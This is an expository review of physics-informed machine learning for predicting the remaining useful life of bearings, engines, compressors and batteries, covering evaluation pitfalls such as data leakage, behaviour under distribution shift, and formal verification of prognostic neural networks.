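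Vibration energy showed almost no trend for the energy rule to use until the bearing was about to fail. The rule also required predicted RUL to rise whenever vibration eased, and under constraint-guided training the predictions for bearing 1-3 tended to rise as the bearing aged. The resulting error of 0.526 is much worse than the 0.289 from always predicting that half the bearing's life remains, and close to the 0.577 from always predicting that the bearing is new, which is dangerous because it overestimates remaining life.

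These useless predictions still scored well for smoothness. Lemmens and colleagues measured smoothness, which they call robustness, by comparing each series of predictions with a smoothed version of itself, so a flat line gets a perfect score of 1. The constraint-guided energy rule raised the score from the baseline's 0.773 to 0.893 on bearing 1-3, and from 0.744 to 0.917 on bearing 1-4. These were the highest scores for either bearing, even though the model with this rule had the largest errors.

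In the private dataset, vibration energy rose more steadily, with a marked increase after about 100 minutes on the bearing from 18 February. This gave the energy penalty a useful signal, and at the medium weight the penalty cut that bearing's error from 0.135 to 0.097. Under constraint-guided monotonicity, however, the midway increase in vibration made the predictions drop steeply, away from the straight line. Lemmens and colleagues point out that the straight line simplifies how damage develops.

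Constraint-guided training did not make the rules hold on new bearings either. Lemmens and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how consistently predictions fell over time, where −1 means they never rose. With the monotonicity constraint applied in training, predictions for the four test bearings scored between −0.868 and −0.972.

Four test bearings are too few to show which method is better in general. The ten training runs measure the effect of random starting points, but not how results would vary between bearings. Compared with the baseline, the constraint-guided runs also added start and end requirements and removed the error term, so the fall from 0.165 to 0.125 cannot be credited to monotonicity alone. When the researchers put the error term back, the predictions resembled the baseline's and were no more accurate.

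The penalty results are a cleaner comparison because only the penalty was added. At the lowest weight, the monotonicity penalty reduced the error on three of the four bearings by 5% to 21%. But Lemmens and colleagues reported test-bearing results for every weight instead of first choosing one on the validation bearing, so the best result in the table would overstate the gain a developer could expect.

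### A monotonicity penalty on 11 bearings

Wang, Vidal and Pozo (2026) ran a larger ablation in *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction* and found almost no benefit from the monotonicity penalty. They trained a transformer with and without the penalty on bearings from the public XJTU-SY dataset, testing each bearing in turn on a model not trained on that bearing. The penalty lowered the average error from 0.1428 to 0.1387, about 3%.

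The error fell on six bearings and rose on five. Bearing 3-5 accounts for more than nine-tenths of the net improvement. Without it, the average improvement is only 0.0004. A paired t-test on the 11 differences gives a p-value of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain the result.

The choice of bearings probably also favoured the penalty. The researchers excluded any of the dataset's 15 bearings that degraded irregularly or showed no clear trend, and these are the bearings on which an assumption of steady decline is most likely to fail.

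### The same bearing in training and testing

Many impressive results in the bearing literature come from models tested on the same bearings they were trained on. This is a form of data leakage, in which the test data contain clues that would not be available in service. Each bearing and its mounting produce a slightly different vibration pattern, so a network that has learned to associate one bearing's pattern with an inner-race fault can classify that bearing correctly without detecting the fault itself.

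Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test data. Removing bearings from the training set instead would also have given the network less to learn from. They scored each network by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher fault score to a random recording with the fault than to a random one without it. Guessing would score 50%.

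Networks trained on raw vibration from three Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recordings, one for each type of fault, scored 100% on the training bearings under different loads but 63% on other bearings. The other bearings also had faults of a different size, which may explain part of the drop. On data from Paderborn University, the score was 87% for the training bearings in a new operating condition and 54% for other bearings.

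Researchers have known about the problem for years. A survey cited by Vieira and colleagues found that 40 of 41 CWRU studies published between 2008 and 2020 were open to this bias. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) proposed a way to divide the data that avoids it. But Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found none that reported keeping each bearing entirely in either the training or the test set. Eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores above 97%.

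Overlapping samples make leakage worse. If each sample has 30 successive readings and the next starts one reading later, the two share 29 readings. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) assigned such samples at random to training and testing, and its network identified a bearing's stage of life with 99.9% accuracy. When the paper instead cut the record into separate blocks before assigning samples, accuracy fell to 30%. The first stage covered 55% of the bearing's life, so always guessing that stage would probably have done better.

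Even the stricter method does not keep each machine's data entirely in either training or testing. The bearing blocks all came from one run-to-failure test, so the result does not apply to any other bearing. For the C-MAPSS engines, the blocks were about 150 cycles long and the engines lasted 206 cycles on average, so readings from the same engine could still appear in both training and testing.

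Leakage can hide the benefit of physics as well as exaggerate it. On the Paderborn data, Vieira and colleagues compared raw vibration with the envelope spectrum, an input designed around the physics of bearing faults. The envelope spectrum raised the score by 23 percentage points on bearings that were not in the training data, but by only one point on training bearings in a new condition, because the network could already do well by recognising those bearings.

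### Settings chosen on the test machines

A developer can also leak information by using the test machines to choose a model's settings. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) warns that researchers who keep reusing a test set can end up fitting the noise in it.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In the Lemmens experiment, the baseline's error on bearing 1-3 averaged 0.165, with a standard deviation of 0.027 between training runs. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions with that spread and reports the best. On average, the best of ten results lies about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer would expect to report

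0.165 − 1.54 × 0.027 ≈ 0.123.

That apparent gain is as large as the one from constraint-guided monotonicity, but it reflects no real improvement. Lemmens and colleagues avoided this particular error by averaging all ten runs.

The remedy is to choose settings on separate validation machines. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) does this for C-MAPSS. In FD001, it trains on 85 of the 100 training engines, chooses settings on the other 15, and keeps the 100 test engines separate.

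Test data can also leak into physics-informed models through the constants in their equations. Braun and colleagues give the example of Abiria and colleagues (2025), who fitted the constants of Paris' law and another fatigue law to their whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The physical part of the model therefore contained information about the test specimens, an advantage that a purely data-driven model would not have had.

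### Weak baselines and selective publication

The choice of baseline can create an apparent gain even when the test data are clean. In the C-MAPSS experiment by Shamim and colleagues, their new network classified engine condition with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a plain convolutional network. That comparison alone would suggest an improvement of about five percentage points. But a network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers reached 84.2%, and they reported that their design had not beaten it.

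For a fair comparison, researchers should tune the baseline as much as the physics-informed model and report the extra resources that adding physics requires. Braun and colleagues found that researchers almost never measured these resources. In one study that reported times, a physics-informed network took about 100 times as long to train as the fastest competing model, although both made predictions at similar speeds.

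Journals and researchers may also favour positive results. Scores vary more by chance in small tests, so a literature built on them will contain many lucky results if the unlucky ones go unpublished. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found an unusually high share of positive results in research on solving fluid equations with machine learning, and concluded that negative results were going unreported. This is a neighbouring field, but many prognostic models use the same methods. Braun and colleagues' preference for higher-ranked journals would not correct such a bias and could strengthen it.

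### Gains that survive better controls

One of the clearest positive results comes from the envelope spectrum. Each time a ball strikes a pit in a race, the bearing rings briefly at a high frequency. The envelope is the strength of this ringing over time, and its spectrum has peaks at the bearing's fault frequencies, the rates at which the strikes repeat.

Vieira and colleagues trained the same type of network on raw vibration, on its ordinary frequency spectrum and on the envelope spectrum. They kept every test bearing out of training and averaged the AUROC scores over many splits of the data (100 for the Paderborn and Ottawa sets).

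| Dataset | Faulty examples in training | Raw vibration | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | 7 | 55% | 64% | 80% |
| CWRU | 12 | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| Ottawa | 24 | 91% | 93% | 90% |

The gain was largest where the network had the fewest faulty bearings to learn from, and it disappeared on the most varied dataset. This fits the theory that prior knowledge can make up for missing data, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The Paderborn scores had standard deviations of 13 to 20 percentage points, and all 100 divisions reused the same 17 bearings.

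This experiment tested fault diagnosis rather than RUL prediction, and the physics was in the model's input. The improved detector was far from good enough to replace an inspection. When Vieira and colleagues set it to catch 90% of faults in the Paderborn data, it raised false alarms on 24% of recordings without an inner-race fault and 60% of those without an outer-race fault.

Physics-informed features also improved battery voltage predictions for electric aircraft that take off vertically. In *Impact of Physics-Informed Features on Neural Network Complexity* (2026), they reduced the error of a network with one layer of 32 neurons from 61.0 to 27.7 millivolts. A larger network without these features, with four layers of 128 neurons, still had an error of 39.2 millivolts. But voltage is much easier to learn than RUL, because every measurement of a battery provides a new correct value, while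 a part provides only one failure time.

*Bridging battery design and health assessment through virtual sensing and physics-informed learning* (2026) comes closer to prognosis. Its models had to forecast a battery's loss of capacity from as little as the first 2% of the battery's record. Over ten random starting points, the best convolutional network's forecasts levelled off after about 10% capacity loss and missed the faster ageing that followed. This error would make a battery appear to have more life left than it did. The physics-informed network's forecasts remained stable. Physics should help most in this situation, but the competitor was a different kind of network, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the physics.

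## Does the advantage survive new operating conditions, machines and faults?

Built-in physics should still help when the damage mechanism stays the same and only its inputs change, but it can mislead when the mechanism changes. Experiments give some support to the first claim, but very few test a model on something truly new, and those that do rarely compare it with a purely data-driven model given the same data.

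A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in service. Most of the comparisons in the previous section involved only small shifts, but an airline will use a model on engines, routes and faults that its developers never recorded.

### Which changes should physics survive?

Physical knowledge of bearing faults can still apply when the shaft speed changes. In the 13-ball bearing described earlier, a pit in the outer race causes 168 strikes a second when the shaft turns 30 times a second, and a pit in the inner race causes 222. At 40 turns a second, the outer-race pit causes 224. A network that learned these frequencies only at the lower speed could therefore misclassify an outer-race fault as an inner-race one. The physical formula still gives the correct frequencies because shaft speed is one of its inputs.

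Paris' law can carry over to a new load in the same way. If the stress range on the fuselage crack rises from 100 to 130 MPa, the law predicts that its life will be divided by 1.3³, from 34,700 flights to about 15,800, even if no recorded crack grew at 130 MPa. But if the aircraft moves to a coastal base where salt corrosion doubles the crack's growth per flight, the life at 100 MPa falls to about 17,350 flights, while a model with the old constants still predicts 34,700.

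| Change | What physics can carry over | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New load or speed | The wear law, if load and speed are inputs | A higher load may start a different kind of damage |
| Another unit of the same type | The general shape of the wear curve | Constants fitted to other units may give the wrong rate |
| Changed or drifting sensor | Relations between the true temperatures, pressures and flows | The model may treat a sensor error as wear or recovery |
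| Missing data | Growth during the gap, if the loads are known | The gap may hide an overload |
| Maintenance | The wear law, restarted from the right condition | Cleaning may improve the readings without repairing a crack |
| New failure mode | General laws such as conservation of energy | The model may attribute new symptoms to a fault it already covers |

A correct physical law can also magnify a sensor error. Because the crack's life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress, a strain gauge that drifts until it reads 10% low would make Paris' law overestimate that life by 37%.

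### How domain adaptation can erase the signs of wear

Domain adaptation is a common way to reuse a model on a new fleet that has no failure records yet. One widely used version trains three connected networks on data from the old and new fleets:

1. A feature extractor converts sensor readings from both fleets into a smaller set of numbers, called features.
2. A predictor estimates remaining useful life (RUL) from the features. Developers can measure its error only on the old fleet, where they know the failure times.
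3. A classifier tries to work out from the features which fleet each reading came from.
4. Training adjusts the extractor to reduce the predictor's error and increase the classifier's error.

If the classifier does no better than chance, the features from the two fleets are hard to tell apart. The predictor should then work on the new fleet too, provided that the same features correspond to the same remaining life in both. Other versions replace the classifier with a direct measure of how far apart the two sets of features are, such as the difference between their averages.

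This can go badly wrong if the new fleet contains only healthy engines. Suppose wear steadily raises an engine's exhaust temperature in cruise from 600°C to 650°C. The old fleet's complete records then average 625°C, with a standard deviation of about 14°C. The new fleet's engines average 600°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C from measurement noise. Healthy engines in the two fleets behave identically, so no correction is necessary.

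Now suppose the extractor calculates a single feature from the temperature T:

z = aT + b,

with the same a and b for both fleets. The averages of z differ by 25a and the standard deviations by about 12a. Only a = 0 removes both differences, and that removes the temperature from the feature altogether. The predictor would then give every engine the same RUL. If the old engines lasted 200 flights, that would be about 100 flights, even for an engine with five flights left.

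In practice, step 2 makes this outcome less likely, because discarding the temperature increases the error on the old fleet. Training therefore reaches a compromise that weakens the signal but may not erase it. A more flexible extractor might instead amplify the new fleet's measurement noise until it resembled a lifetime of wear.

Aligning the fleets by operating profile avoids a related mistake. Suppose a healthy engine reads 640°C in climb and 600°C in cruise. Healthy engines in an old fleet that spends half its time in each phase would average 620°C, while those in a new fleet that spends 10% of its time in climb and the rest in cruise would average 604°C. Aligning the overall averages would treat this 16°C gap as a difference between the engines. Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues (2024) instead aligned each phase of flight with the same phase in the other fleet. *Towards Real-World RUL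 Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (Zhang, Prakash and Tang, 2026) cites this work as showing that operating profiles can improve transfer between fleets that fly different missions.

Profile alignment removes only the 16°C that comes from the mix of flights. The old fleet's cruise records still average 25°C hotter than the new fleet's because they include worn engines. To avoid erasing that difference, developers could align only the healthy early records from both fleets. They would then have to assume that wear affects both fleets in the same way, which they could not test until the new fleet's engines began to wear out.

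### Compressors on commercial aircraft

Zhang and colleagues used flight records covering 18 centrifugal air compressors from entry into service to removal. These compressors supply pressurised air for the cabin and for de-icing. Collins Aerospace provided the data and funded the research.

Their main health indicator is surge margin, which measures how far a compressor operates from the point where its airflow becomes unstable. Dirt and blade erosion reduce the margin over thousands of hours, but a change from cruise to descent can alter it by a similar amount within one flight. The researchers therefore kept only readings from climb and cruise, when surge margin is most sensitive to wear, and averaged them over many flights.

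They then calculated two features from the average margin SM after t flight hours:

f_A = SM/t and f_B = (SM₀ − SM)/t.

SM₀ is the compressor's own starting margin. Using it as a baseline accounts for the different starting margins of compressors in different positions on an aircraft, and requires no failure records from the new unit.

The models also received a clock, which represents flight hours as sine and cosine waves. At first, the clock's period was the same for every compressor. This is a problem when a new compressor lasts much longer than those used in training, because its later hours fall in a part of the wave that was absent from the training data. The adaptive version extrapolates the early decline in surge margin to an estimated end-of-life level and sets the period to match the resulting lifespan.

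In one experiment, the researchers trained models on two compressors from one aircraft, with lives of about 6,900 and 6,300 hours, and tested them on three other compressors. The table gives the average absolute error in hours for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Inputs | Same aircraft, new position (9,665-hour life) | New aircraft, same position (6,600 hours) | New aircraft and position (11,300 hours) |
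|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock only | 1,558 | 593 | 1,150 |
| Surge-margin features only | 1,342 | 435 | 1,730 |
| Features and fixed clock | 1,530 | 128 | 1,952 |
| Features and adaptive clock | 1,222 | 245 | 1,149 |

The physical features helped most on the compressor whose life was similar to those in training. On the test least like the training data, a prediction based only on elapsed time had the same average error as the complete method, although the complete method made fewer large errors. Switching the learning method to Gaussian process regression, with the same inputs, reduced the error on that test to 761 hours.

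A simpler physical model did worse on all three compressors, with errors of 1,477 to 2,690 hours. It assumed that surge margin declines at an average rate estimated from the two training units, with random variation around that rate. Surge margin also declined in the new compressors, but at a different rate.

A larger test held out each of the 18 compressors in turn and trained on the other 17. The average error was 1,276 hours with the fixed clock, 426 with the adaptive clock, and 412 when Gaussian process regression replaced gradient boosting. The Gaussian process had a lower error than the fixed-clock model on 16 compressors. On the other two, the error rose from 734 to 877 hours and from 716 to 1,129. The early surge-margin readings from these two compressors had almost no consistent trend, which made their lifespans hard to estimate.

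These compressors were new to the models, although the researchers had used all the units to select surge margin as the best indicator. Every model in the 18-compressor test received the surge-margin features and none learned directly from raw sensor data, so the test did not compare physics with a purely data-driven approach. The fall from 1,276 to 426 hours shows the benefit of adjusting the clock, which itself relies on surge margin. f_A may also largely track flight hours. If surge margin halves while flight hours grow from 100 to 10,000, f_A falls by a factor of 200, and the hours alone account for a factor of 100.

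The errors in hours are also smaller than an operator would see. The models predict r, the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours using each compressor's true lifespan. An operator doesn't know that lifespan, but could estimate RUL from the hours already flown:

RUL = t r/(1 − r).

For the 11,300-hour compressor, the 761-hour error is 6.7% of its life. If the model overestimated r by that amount at mid-life, this formula would give an RUL about 1,760 hours too long.

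Maintenance could cause a further error. Suppose surge margin starts at 20%, the end-of-life level is 12%, and the margin falls by one percentage point in the first 1,000 hours. At that rate, the estimated life is 8,000 hours. If cleaning restores half a point during that period, the apparent decline halves and the estimate doubles to 16,000 hours, even if cleaning has not slowed the underlying erosion.

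The records end with planned removals, which is the most serious limitation for a safety argument. The models therefore learned to predict when an airline would remove a compressor, which may be long before it would have failed.

### Separating wear from flight conditions

A different approach is to build the causes of a sensor reading into the model. An engine's readings depend on both its flight conditions and its wear. In *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning*, Bajarunas, Baptista and colleagues (2024) therefore use an encoder that reduces the readings to a damage estimate and a decoder that tries to reconstruct them from that estimate and the flight conditions.

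The decoder already receives altitude, speed and throttle setting, so the damage estimate doesn't need to repeat them. This makes the encoder more likely to use the estimate for changes that flight conditions cannot explain, such as wear, but does not guarantee it. The researchers also tested penalties that push the estimate towards a consistent trend over time.

They tested the method on simulated N-CMAPSS engines and on real lithium-ion batteries with randomised use, comparing performance within and outside the training distribution. It produced better health indicators than residual methods, which learn how a healthy machine behaves and treat deviations from that behaviour as damage. Residual methods are vulnerable to new operating conditions because an unfamiliar flight can also cause deviations. The new method did about as well as a supervised model trained on true health values, although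 it was not trained on them itself.

This comparison is stronger than most because the competing data-driven methods had at least as much information. The researchers also found that giving flight conditions to both the encoder and the decoder worked less well, which supports their choice of structure. But all the simulated engines came from a single N-CMAPSS subset with one failure mode, in which the efficiency and flow of the low-pressure turbine and the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine decline. The engine test therefore provides no evidence about new failure modes. Maintenance between flights also slightly improves engine health in the data, so the assumption of steady decline holds only approximately.

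An earlier paper, *Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), used a much more detailed physical model. This engine performance model inferred quantities that sensors cannot measure, such as turbine efficiency, and a neural network then took these estimates as input along with the ordinary readings. According to Zhang and colleagues, hybrids of this kind predict RUL accurately further ahead than purely data-driven models and need less training data.

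Such a hybrid should adapt well to a new altitude, because the performance model already describes how altitude affects a healthy engine. It could do worse after a design change that the performance model doesn't include. According to Fink and colleagues, estimating unmeasured quantities in this way has weaknesses, including limited transfer between operating regimes and the need for recalibration. They also warn of negative transfer, where training on simulated data makes a model worse on the real machine.

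A more recent hybrid for diesel engines, by S. K. Singh and colleagues (2024), also feeds simulated quantities to a neural network. According to Braun and colleagues, it performed better than a purely data-driven network under sensor noise and at unseen engine speeds, and raised fewer false alarms in normal operation. The data came from a real engine on a test bed. However, the hybrid diagnosed fuel-injection faults rather than predicting RUL, and it had an extra learned component, so physics may not account for the whole gain.

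### Missing and noisy data

Physics could help a model handle gaps in sensor data because wear continues even when the sensors record nothing. Zhuang and colleagues tested this idea on their model, which has a built-in drift towards failure. They removed individual readings at random, deleted continuous blocks, shifted the recorded times and added noise that increased as each simulated engine deteriorated. They applied the same disturbances to seven competing models.

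The table gives root-mean-square errors on N-CMAPSS, in flight cycles. Each competing result comes from whichever of the seven models did best in that condition.

| Condition | Model with drift | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|
| Half the readings missing, with occasional gaps | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Gaps four times as long | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Rate of gaps six times as high | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| Timing errors five times as large | 9.9 | 14.1 |
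| Strongest increase in noise with wear | 12.3 | 14.2 |

With 90% of readings missing from the older C-MAPSS data, the model's error on FD004 was 22.2 cycles, compared with 24.8 for the best competitor. With the same share missing but another research group's settings, the model did worse than a competitor on two of the four sets. Its error was 18.2 against 15.9 on FD002 and 19.8 against 19.0 on FD004. Zhuang and colleagues nevertheless say that it had the lowest error on every set.

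The competing models differ from the proposed one in much more than physics, so the ablation is better evidence of what the physics adds. Removing the drift made predictions worse, but so did removing the mask-aware encoder, which contains no wear physics. During a gap in the data, the drift at least pushes the health estimate in the cautious direction. But if a fault grows faster than the learned drift, the prediction will still be too late.

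The artificial disturbances are also easier in some ways than real ones. C-MAPSS has 21 sensors, so even when 90% of readings disappear at random, about two remain in an average cycle. In service, the same fault might damage both the machine and the sensor cable, cutting off the data when they matter most. At the strongest noise setting, the noise variance is four times as high at failure as in a healthy engine, so a model could learn to use the noise as a sign of wear.

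Salinas-Camus and colleagues also tested how noise affected three data-driven models that each received data from one sensor. Noise raised the error from 38 to 47 cycles for a recurrent network and from 24 to 67 for a particle filter, which tracks many possible wear curves at once. The error rose only from 34 to 37 cycles for an adaptive semi-Markov model, which divides wear into stages and adjusts their expected lengths to each engine. Such models usually allow damage to move only forward through the stages, so a general assumption about wear may have helped even without engine-specific equations.

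This experiment used the same kind of noise in the training and test data, so it measured performance with poor sensors, not performance after a shift between training and service. Random noise also tends to average out over many readings, but slow sensor drift does not, and it can look exactly like gradual wear.

### A fault the model has never seen

The same three models did much worse when the test included a new fault. Salinas-Camus and colleagues trained them on FD001 engines, whose high-pressure compressors deteriorate, and tested them on FD003, which adds fan deterioration. The flight condition stayed the same.

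| Model | Error on the known fault | Error on FD003 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 38 cycles | 94 cycles |
| Adaptive semi-Markov model | 34 cycles | 82 cycles |
| Particle filter | 24 cycles | 110 cycles |

FD003 also contains the compressor fault from training, so these averages may understate the error on engines with the new fault. Some FD003 engines lasted far longer than those in FD001, which would tend to make the predicted failures too early. A new fault that shortened engine life would instead push predictions too late, which is the dangerous kind of error.

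None of these models was physics-informed, so the experiment shows how severe the problem can be but not whether physics would reduce it. There is little reason to expect physics to help with a failure mechanism that it leaves out. Suppose a bearing model calculates the growth of a spall from metal debris in the oil, but the bearing's cage cracks and sheds almost no metal. The model would correctly calculate that the spall is hardly growing, and so predict a long life for a bearing about to fail. Dai and colleagues caution that learned equation solvers can also fail without warning outside their training range.

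More general physics could still help. An energy balance might reveal extra friction from the cracked cage even though the spall equation could not. This would be evidence that something is wrong, but it would not predict how long the bearing will last.

### How much the evidence supports claims of robustness

The 2026 review by Braun and colleagues found that studies often report better performance under changed conditions, but mostly within the range covered by their training data. For example, a model trained at 1,000 and 2,000 revolutions per minute and tested at 1,500 only has to interpolate. Almost no studies tested models outside that range, in new environments or on new machines. Some physics-informed models were also trained on simulations of conditions missing from their competitors' data, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from the physics and how much from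 the wider training data.

The review judged the evidence on robustness inconclusive, partly because researchers use the word for different things. Some mean resistance to noise, and others mean steady accuracy across battery chemistries or a low rate of false alarms. Lemmens and colleagues mean smooth predictions, which can still be inaccurate. One study of false alarms used a single turbine with one documented fault.

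The best results still show that physics can help under unfamiliar conditions. In the cleanest experiment, Vieira and colleagues found that a network given a physics-based input, the envelope spectrum, diagnosed faults in unseen bearings better than the same type of network without it on two of three datasets. Physics also helped the health indicators from Bajarunas and colleagues under changing flight conditions, and the diesel hybrid at new speeds on a real engine.

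In each of these experiments, the developers already knew about the kinds of fault or wear involved. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using physics to transfer a model to another bearing or a new speed than for relying on physics when a different part begins to fail.

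## What can be proved about a trained prognostic model?

Testing shows what a network predicts for the inputs tried, while formal verification can establish what it predicts for every input in a stated set, including combinations of readings that no machine has yet produced. But the proof covers only the network's arithmetic, so its value for a real bearing depends on which property engineers choose to prove.

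A property is a precise requirement, such as "whenever vibration is between 3 and 5 millimetres per second, the predicted remaining useful life (RUL) is at most 75 hours". A program called a verifier searches for a proof that the network meets the requirement throughout that range, or for a counterexample, an input that violates it. The verifier may find neither if it runs out of time or its calculations are too approximate.

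### A network with two units

Suppose a tiny network predicts RUL in hours from one vibration reading x. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)

h₂ = max(0, x − 4)

RUL = 100 − 30h₁ + 20h₂.

Interval propagation, the simplest way to bound the output, tracks only the lowest and highest values at each step. As x goes from 3 to 5, h₁ goes from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 1. The highest RUL these intervals allow is 100 − 30 + 20 = 90 hours, and the lowest is 100 − 90 + 0 = 10 hours.

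A bound of 90 hours neither proves nor refutes the 75-hour property. To reach 90, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1. But h₁ equals 1 only when x is 3, and h₂ is then 0. The bound is loose because interval propagation ignores that both units receive the same reading.

Splitting the range at 4, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem. Below 4, h₂ is zero and RUL is 100 − 30(x − 2), which falls from 70 to 40 hours. Above 4, the formula simplifies to 80 − 10x, which falls from 40 to 30. RUL therefore never exceeds 70 hours, and the property holds. If the limit were 60 hours, a reading of 3 would be a counterexample.

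The same approach proves monotonicity, meaning that more vibration never increases the predicted RUL. The prediction is flat below a reading of 2, falls by 30 hours per unit of vibration between 2 and 4, and falls by 10 hours per unit above 4.

### Larger networks

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such units can produce more than a million. Exact solvers are designed to avoid checking every case. Some represent each unit's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and use an optimiser to search for a counterexample. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search through the cases with arithmetic that rules many of them out.

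Verifiers can also use better bounds. In the example, h₂ is never more than (x − 3)/2 when x is between 3 and 5. Substituting that line for h₂ gives

RUL ≤ 100 − 30(x − 2) + 10(x − 3) = 130 − 20x,

which is at most 70 hours. This proves the property without splitting the range, because the line preserves part of the connection between the two units. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that year's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combined bounds of this kind with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases.

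Reachable-set methods calculate the set of values that each layer of a network can produce and pass it to the next layer. A common representation is the star set, which consists of a centre, several directions in which values can move, and linear limits on how far they move. An approximate reachable set contains every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. If the whole set satisfies the required property, the property is proved, but a violation in the set may not correspond to any real input.

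Smooth activation functions such as tanh make exact proof harder because they can't be split into finitely many straight pieces. *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) tested four general-purpose SMT solvers on networks trained with electric-motor data and found that the solvers could verify networks with smooth functions only to a limited extent. This matters for prognostics because standard LSTM networks use such functions.

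### The ForMuLA project and its benchmark

In their ForMuLA project, completed in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a convolutional network that estimated the RUL of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes the work.

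Kirov and colleagues wanted to prove that the network was stable, meaning that small changes in its input caused only limited changes in the predicted remaining useful life (RUL), and that it was monotonic. Ideally, both properties would hold for every possible input, but to make the problem manageable, they replaced these global properties with local ones around points in the test data. They combined bounds on the network's output with simulations to search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

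EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help to show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger problems. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes a public benchmark based on the project. The benchmark has been part of the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, since 2022, and its results are the easiest for others to check.

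The benchmark contains three convolutional networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list them as having 60,000 to 262,000 adjustable parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Collins supplied three types of property:

| Property | Inputs that can vary | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 to 16 readings, by 5% to 40% | Predicted RUL stays close to its original value |
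| Monotonicity | Shifts of 5% to 20% from a test point | Predicted RUL does not move in the wrong direction |
| If-then | Stated ranges of inputs | Predicted RUL stays within a stated range |

According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all the problems in a benchmark may total at most six hours. Developers could therefore run a set of checks like this every time they retrain a model, although a verifier may not settle every problem in that time.

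The stability properties are easier to check because they involve changes to few readings. Even 16 readings are 4% of the smallest network's 400 inputs. A sensor that drifts throughout the period covered by the input could change many more.

### What happens when more readings can vary

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) measures how the computation needed for verification rises. The network it tests predicts the remaining useful life of a simulated C-MAPSS engine from 17 types of measurement over 30 time steps.

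| Measurements that could vary | Average time per check |
|---|---|
| One type, last time step only | 1.1–1.3 seconds |
| All 17 types, last time step only | 9.7–11.2 seconds |
| One type, all 30 time steps | 33–108 seconds |
| All 17 types, all 30 time steps | Dropped as too expensive |

Pal and colleagues required every possible prediction to lie within 10 cycles of the engine's true RUL. When noise affected only the last time step, the network met this requirement at 13 of 100 points, whatever the noise level. The main problem was that the network's predictions did not follow the true RUL well even without noise.

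This requirement is more useful than ordinary stability because it compares predictions with the truth instead of with the network's own earlier output. But engineers can check it only on records from engines with known failure times.

Their monotonicity check was weaker because they fitted a straight line to successive RUL bounds and treated a downward slope as a guarantee that RUL was falling. A downward line also fits the predictions 100, 99, 103 and 97, even though the third is higher than the second. Their formal definition also allows RUL to rise, because it compares each changed input only with the starting point. RUL could fall from 70 to 40 hours as vibration increased, then rise to 60 as vibration increased further, and still satisfy the definition at the starting point.

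### Stress predictions at Airbus

Airbus has studied networks that predict stress in aircraft structures. Maintenance programmes often assume that all the aircraft in a fleet have had similar, demanding histories. Calculating the stress on each aircraft would allow schedules better suited to its own history, but detailed simulations are too slow for routine use. Airbus therefore trains networks to imitate the simulations.

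In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested research prototypes that predicted 81 stresses from 216 loads. When each load changed by up to 5%, the test allowed a predicted stress above 10 in magnitude, on the network's normalised scale, to change by up to 5%, and a smaller one by up to 1 unit.

They first ran a fast search for counterexamples, then tried to prove the remaining cases with approximate bounds, and used an exact solver only on those still undecided. The table gives results for 1,000 test points after two amounts of training, measured in epochs (passes through the training data).

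| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by counterexample search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved with approximate bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved with the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Total time | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time using only the exact solver | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The combined method gave a definite result for every point and was much faster than the exact solver alone. It also showed that more training had not made the network more stable, and that some of the 81 outputs were much easier to disturb than others. Developers can use the counterexamples to decide what to improve.

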